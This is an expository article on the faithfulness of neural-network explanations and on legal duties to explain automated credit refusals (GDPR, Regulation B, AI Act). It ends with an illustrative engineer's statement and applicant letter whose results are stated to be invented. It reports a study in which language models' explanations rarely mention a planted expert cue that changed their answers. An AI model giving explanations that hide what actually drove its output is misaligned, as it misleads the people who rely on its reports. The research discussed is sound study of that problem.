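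The steering evidence is weaker than the evidence from the swaps. To change the month by moving the sum along the circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete". The phrase "the addition mechanism" is also a simplification, because the mechanism consists of 28 neurons in clusters that each handle one circle. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) observes that each of these parallel computations is ambiguous until combined with the others.

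### Training an explanation against the computation

If models learn to explain and to compute separately, one remedy is to train the explanation on the computation. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, did this for classifiers that judge an image and a text together, for example to decide whether a meme is offensive. Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns the input into a vector, and a head, which turns the vector into a decision. The classifier stays frozen throughout. CAuSE passes the vector to GPT-2 small, which writes a sentence such as "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes". Another small network converts GPT-2's word scores back into a vector, and a copy of the head makes a decision from that. The training has four goals:

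1. The sentences should resemble reference explanations, which people wrote or checked.
2. The copied head should give the same output as the original.
3. The two heads should still agree after an interchange intervention on a random 20% of their neurons.
4. The two heads should have similar weights.

To measure faithfulness, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues adjust the encoder's vector until the classifier changes its decision, then check whether the explainer's decision changes to match. For example, a faithful explainer should switch from "offensive" to "not offensive" when the classifier does. Some outputs name no decision, so the researchers combine the agreement score with the share of outputs that do, using an average that is low if either number is low.

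Across four classifiers and three datasets, CAuSE had a better combined score in 10 of 12 cases than both the version trained on the first goal alone and the version trained on the first two. Its scores ranged from 25% to 81%. Some of the gain came from producing more usable outputs. For one meme classifier, CAuSE had a combined score of 53%, compared with 18% for training on the first goal alone. Its agreement was lower (55% compared with 83%), but half of its outputs were usable instead of a tenth.

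The measure covers only the decision, so the words after "because" could be wrong without affecting the score. One classifier answered yes when asked whether a picture showed a storm, and CAuSE's explanation was "yes because it is black and white". The classifier may really rely on the lack of color, but checking that would require coloring the picture and seeing whether the answer changes. CAuSE also described an antisemitic meme as offensive because of stereotypes about Muslims. Its decision matched the classifier's, so the explanation counts as faithful whether or not the classifier made the same mistake.

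Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also prove that their explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier if the two heads become identical. This proof has the same gap, since it concerns the path from the vector to the decision and doesn't constrain the sentence's content.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a related objection to a method that describes an activation vector in words and scores the description by how well a second network can rebuild the vector from it. A description can score well because it identifies the right vector, even if it is wrong about what the vector does. If the method always described the vector for a ratio over 40% as "the applicant seems dishonest", the second network could learn to rebuild the vector from those words.

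### Does the explanation use what produced the answer?

We can also test a model's explanations without writing a new explainer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) changes the prompt, and if the decision flips, the explanation should mention the change. *Position* (2026) proposes a test inside the network. We could ask a model which layer retrieves the location of Paris, then replace that layer's activations with those from a sentence about Rome. If the model named the right layer, its output should change from "the capital of France" to "the capital of Italy".

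*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports the most thorough internal test so far. To plant a known cause, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three small open models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models' explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

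An explanation that omits the expert is incomplete, but the omission doesn't show what happened inside. The network might have used the cue while writing the explanation and never mentioned it, or it might have invented a justification from the answer alone. To distinguish these, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer fixed, changed which option the expert had named, and looked for signs that this difference affected the computation of the explanation. Three kinds of evidence looked promising until a matched control removed most of the effect:

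| Evidence | Apparent success | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry the effect | They had more effect than random components | The advantage fell short of the required factor of two |
| Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation run | A shift of 0.194 | Activations from a run with a different cue gave 0.189 |
| A direction encodes which option the expert named | Erasing it had a measurable effect in one model | A direction fitted to scrambled labels had 61–76% of that effect |

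The last control is the most useful to other researchers. The direction for the cue was highly accurate and had a larger effect than a random direction with similar geometry, so a researcher who ran only that comparison would have reported a success. But the effect was only about 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself.

A fourth model passed the test on one of its measures. But the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those for one control and twelve times as large as those for the other, which could explain the pass. Changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so even a pass without these problems wouldn't have shown whether the cue or the agreement mattered. Eftekharizadeh concludes that use of the cue is "not established", so the explanations may still have drawn on it in a way the tests missed. The largest of these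 models has 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

A lender whose model cites the debt ratio should therefore test the explanation separately from the refusal. The lender keeps the answer "refuse" fixed, copies in a ratio of 36%, and measures how much the explanation changes. The change should be larger than the one caused by an edit of the same size along a direction fitted to scrambled ratios. If it isn't, the explanation may still be right about this applicant, but that is little reason to trust the model's explanation for the next one.

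## Writing the reason for the person who will use it

Suppose the tests confirm that the lender's network refused our applicant because debt payments would take more than 40% of income. An engineer changing this behavior needs to know which layer and subspace hold the ratio, while the applicant needs an amount in dollars. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) explains the difference by treating opacity as relative to a person. A system is opaque to someone who lacks the facts they need to explain its output, and people with different roles need different facts.

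### Who asks which question

Zednik determines which explanation each person needs by asking three questions based on Marr's levels. "What" and "why" are computational questions, and "how" is an algorithmic one. The example is also a system that assesses loan risk.

| Person | Question | An answer this person can use |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as a bank teller who enters the data | What? | Enter the date of birth as year, month, day, and pass on the risk value. |
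| Executor, who decides with the help of the output | Why? | A value of 0.794 means that this applicant is a high risk. |
| Examiner, such as a regulator | Why? | The system links a foreign place of birth with high risk. |
| Person affected | Why? | The applicant's income was low. |
| Developer | How? | These internal variables turn the application into a risk value. |

An answer to "what" a system is doing gives its input and output values, while an answer to "why" explains what those values represent in the world, such as a person's income. Zednik concludes that for several of these groups, explaining a system means looking at its surroundings instead of inside it. Developers do have to look inside, though they may learn more from a high-level representation than from the individual weights.

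If we choose the level to suit the reader, we may give a reason that misdescribes the computation. Zednik retells a story, probably invented, about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones in photographs. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks. An officer could use the reason "the picture shows an enemy tank", but the network gave that answer because the sky was cloudy.

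Zednik's framework does exclude this reason, because an answer to "why" has to describe a pattern in the world that the system's inputs and outputs follow. But this requirement is weaker than having to pass interchange interventions. The own-merit and two-check rules always give the same output, so either could serve as an answer to an applicant's "why". Knowing the audience can help us choose among reasons that have passed the causal tests, but we still need the tests.

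### A refused phone contract

A customer in Austria, called CK in the court papers, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing too low. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the assessment company sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

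That information was easy to read and apparently false. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, it showed that she had very good credit, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court listed what CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the formula assigned to her for each factor
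- the intervals within which different data get the same value

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information. Like a proportional cause, the intervals leave out details that didn't affect the score. If everyone between 30 and 39 gets the same points for age, for example, being 34 instead of 36 made no difference.

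The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation is meant to let them contest the decision, so it must also be concise and easy to understand.

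According to the Court, neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty, because neither is "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation" (quoted in Covington's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets*, 2025). The Court also considered telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Its press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that this "could in particular be appropriate", which is a recommendation rather than a set way to comply.

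The recommended explanation answers a what-if question about the inputs, so a lender could give it without knowing which procedure its network follows. But if the lender also tells an applicant that she failed a credit check, it is describing a procedure, and that must be the procedure the network applied.

The judgment also goes further than Zednik expected in 2019. Zednik thought the GDPR might let people learn which factors contributed to a decision, but not how the system calculated it, since the procedures belong to the company. The Court requires companies to explain how they used the data as well. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

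A post on the SAFE Finance Blog, from a financial research institute in Frankfurt, argues that the Court was wrong to deny people the formula, because professional intermediaries could use it to audit the algorithm and simplify it for consumers. The criticism is fair if the explanation written for the applicant is the only one that exists. But the Court rejected the formula as a substitute for an explanation, which doesn't prevent a lender from keeping a technical statement for auditors alongside a plain one for applicants.

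### Specific reasons for refusing credit

American law tries to prevent reasons that tell the applicant too little. Regulation B, which applies to lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal ones. Under the regulation's examples, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, it is not enough for a lender to cite its "internal standards or policies" or to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. These reasons are too general because either could be true of every applicant the lender refuses.

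The lender's reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", a requirement quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2023), applied this requirement to AI in guidance that September. Lenders often choose reasons from a checklist on the regulator's sample forms, but the guidance said they can't if the listed reasons don't reflect the actual one.

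A lender should be careful about relying on that guidance now, because the page for the circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), shows only the notice "Content has been archived". The duty to give specific, principal reasons comes from Regulation B itself, which the CFPB still publishes.

The European ruling excludes reasons that are too detailed to follow, and Regulation B excludes those that are too general to use. The third answer about the loan has roughly the level of detail that satisfies both, because it states which facts about the applicant the system used and how they led to the refusal. Both also require the reason to describe what actually happened, so a lender can't give an inaccurate reason even if it is at the right level.

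### The new right in the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people have this right if a decision relies on certain high-risk systems, has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and in their view harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. For loans, it should therefore matter most when an employee decides using a model's output, since the GDPR right concerns decisions that are solely automated.

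Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the Act's general date of application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, didn't postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing creditworthiness, as the law firm Cobalt notes. It is unclear whether a refused borrower can use Article 86 before then. The amended Act generally applies to systems already on the market by that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

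### What a complete statement contains

None of these laws asks for an IIA. But a lender that has to describe the procedure "actually applied" needs evidence that it has the right procedure, and someone else must be able to check that evidence. A complete statement therefore contains:

1. the decision, the version of the model that made it, and the outcome to compare it with
2. the variable, its value in this case, and the rule that links it to the decision, along with its place in the network and the kind of map that located it
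3. the inputs for which the reason holds
4. the test score, the number of swaps and how the test chose them, and the score for swapping nothing
5. the controls and their results, including any that failed
6. what the statement does not claim

The last item is easy to neglect because it adds no evidence, but without it readers tend to make their own assumptions. An engineer who reads that the network represents the ratio may assume it does so for every customer, and a regulator may assume that a well-tested reason is also a lawful one.

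### The engineer's statement

The statement could look like this for our applicant, who earns $4,000 a month, would owe $1,800 and has a ten-year credit history. The results are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Version 3.2 of the model refused application 1174. |
| Contrast | It would have approved the same applicant with lower debt payments or a higher income. |
| Rule | Refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income, or if the credit history is shorter than two years. |
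| Variable and value | The ratio of payments to income is 45%. The second ground doesn't apply. |
| Place and map | Layer 24, last token of the application. DAS found the ratio in eight dimensions, using a rotation. |
| Inputs covered | Applicants on a salary with monthly incomes of $2,000 to $12,000. The tests include decisions that may be mistakes. |
| Score | The rule matches 1,980 of 2,000 ordinary decisions. In 2,000 new, independent swaps of the ratio, the IIA is 94% (standard 95% confidence interval: 93% to 95%). Where the rule predicts a changed decision, 920 of 1,000 swaps succeed. |
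| Baselines | Swapping nothing scores 50%, because the rule predicts a change in half of the swaps. The same search scores 53% on an untrained network and 54% for a rule about the length of the employer's name. |
| Rival reason | A fixed limit of $1,600 scores 63% in a search of its own. We predicted in writing that the model would approve an applicant with $1,800 in payments and an income of $5,000, whom the fixed limit would exclude. It did. |
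| Other controls | The test swaps use employers and towns that were absent from the search. Ratios of 45% from incomes of $4,000 and $10,000 have the same effect. A search inside the subspace for income or payments alone scores no better than 52%. |
| Swaps in this application | We copied in ratios below 40% from 100 applicants, 50 of whom the model had refused for a short history. The model approved application 1174 in 97 cases. |
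| Changes to this application | The model approves it at every payment tested from $300 (the new loan alone) to $1,600, and at every income tested from $4,500 to $12,000. It still refuses at payments of $1,650, and with a credit history of 20 years. |
| Not claimed | That the rule holds for self-employed applicants or other versions of the model; that no other part of the network holds the ratio; that the model has a belief about the applicant; that the 40% limit is fair or lawful. |

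The last two tests concern the disputed application, and the reason for this refusal depends more on them than on the 94% average. The 50 refused source applicants serve to rule out a subspace that merely encodes the decision.

The swaps alone wouldn't support advice to the applicant, because paying off a debt might also affect the decision in another way. The engineer therefore has to change the application itself and run the model again.

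### The applicant's letter

The lender could write this to the applicant:

> We have refused your loan because your debt payments would be too high for your income. Including this loan, you would pay $1,800 a month out of an income of $4,000, which is 45%. For people on a salary, our automated system normally refuses a loan if payments would be more than 40% of income. The system would have approved your application if your payments had been $1,600 a month or less, or if your income had been $4,500 or more. Your credit history did not cause the refusal, and a longer one would not have changed it. If we have your income or payments wrong, you can send us the correct figures and a member of our staff will review the decision. We can't promise to approve a new application, because our system or your circumstances may have changed by then.

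Every claim about the decision comes from the engineer's statement:

| Claim in the letter | Where it comes from | What the letter leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Payments of 45% of income caused the refusal. | The variable's value and the swaps in this application | The layer, the subspace and the map |
| The system normally refuses salaried people above 40%. | The rule, the inputs covered and the match with ordinary decisions | The exact scores and the range of incomes |
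| Payments of $1,600 or an income of $4,500 would have been enough. | The changes to this application | The individual runs |
| The credit history did not cause the refusal. | The rule's second ground and the run with 20 years of history | The two-year limit |
| A new application might still fail. | The limit to one version of the model | The other things not claimed |

The amounts also follow from the rule, since 40% of $4,000 is $1,600 and $1,800 is 40% of $4,500. The letter includes "normally" because the rule fails to match 20 of the 2,000 ordinary decisions. "$4,500 or more" omits the upper limit of $12,000, but mentioning it would hardly change what someone who earns $4,000 does.

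The engineer's statement can't be inferred from the letter, because networks with different rules could have made the same decisions about this applicant, so an examiner needs both. To find out whether the lender discriminates, the examiner also needs to know how the 40% limit affects different groups of applicants, which neither document covers.

The engineer's statement would not support some sentences that sound natural in such a letter. "We do not lend to people who owe more than $1,600 a month" is false for anyone who earns enough. "Our system believed that you would not repay" claims that the model had a belief nobody tested for. Even the original letter would be unsupported if the lender sent it to a self-employed applicant with the same income and payments, because the engineer's statement covers only people on a salary.
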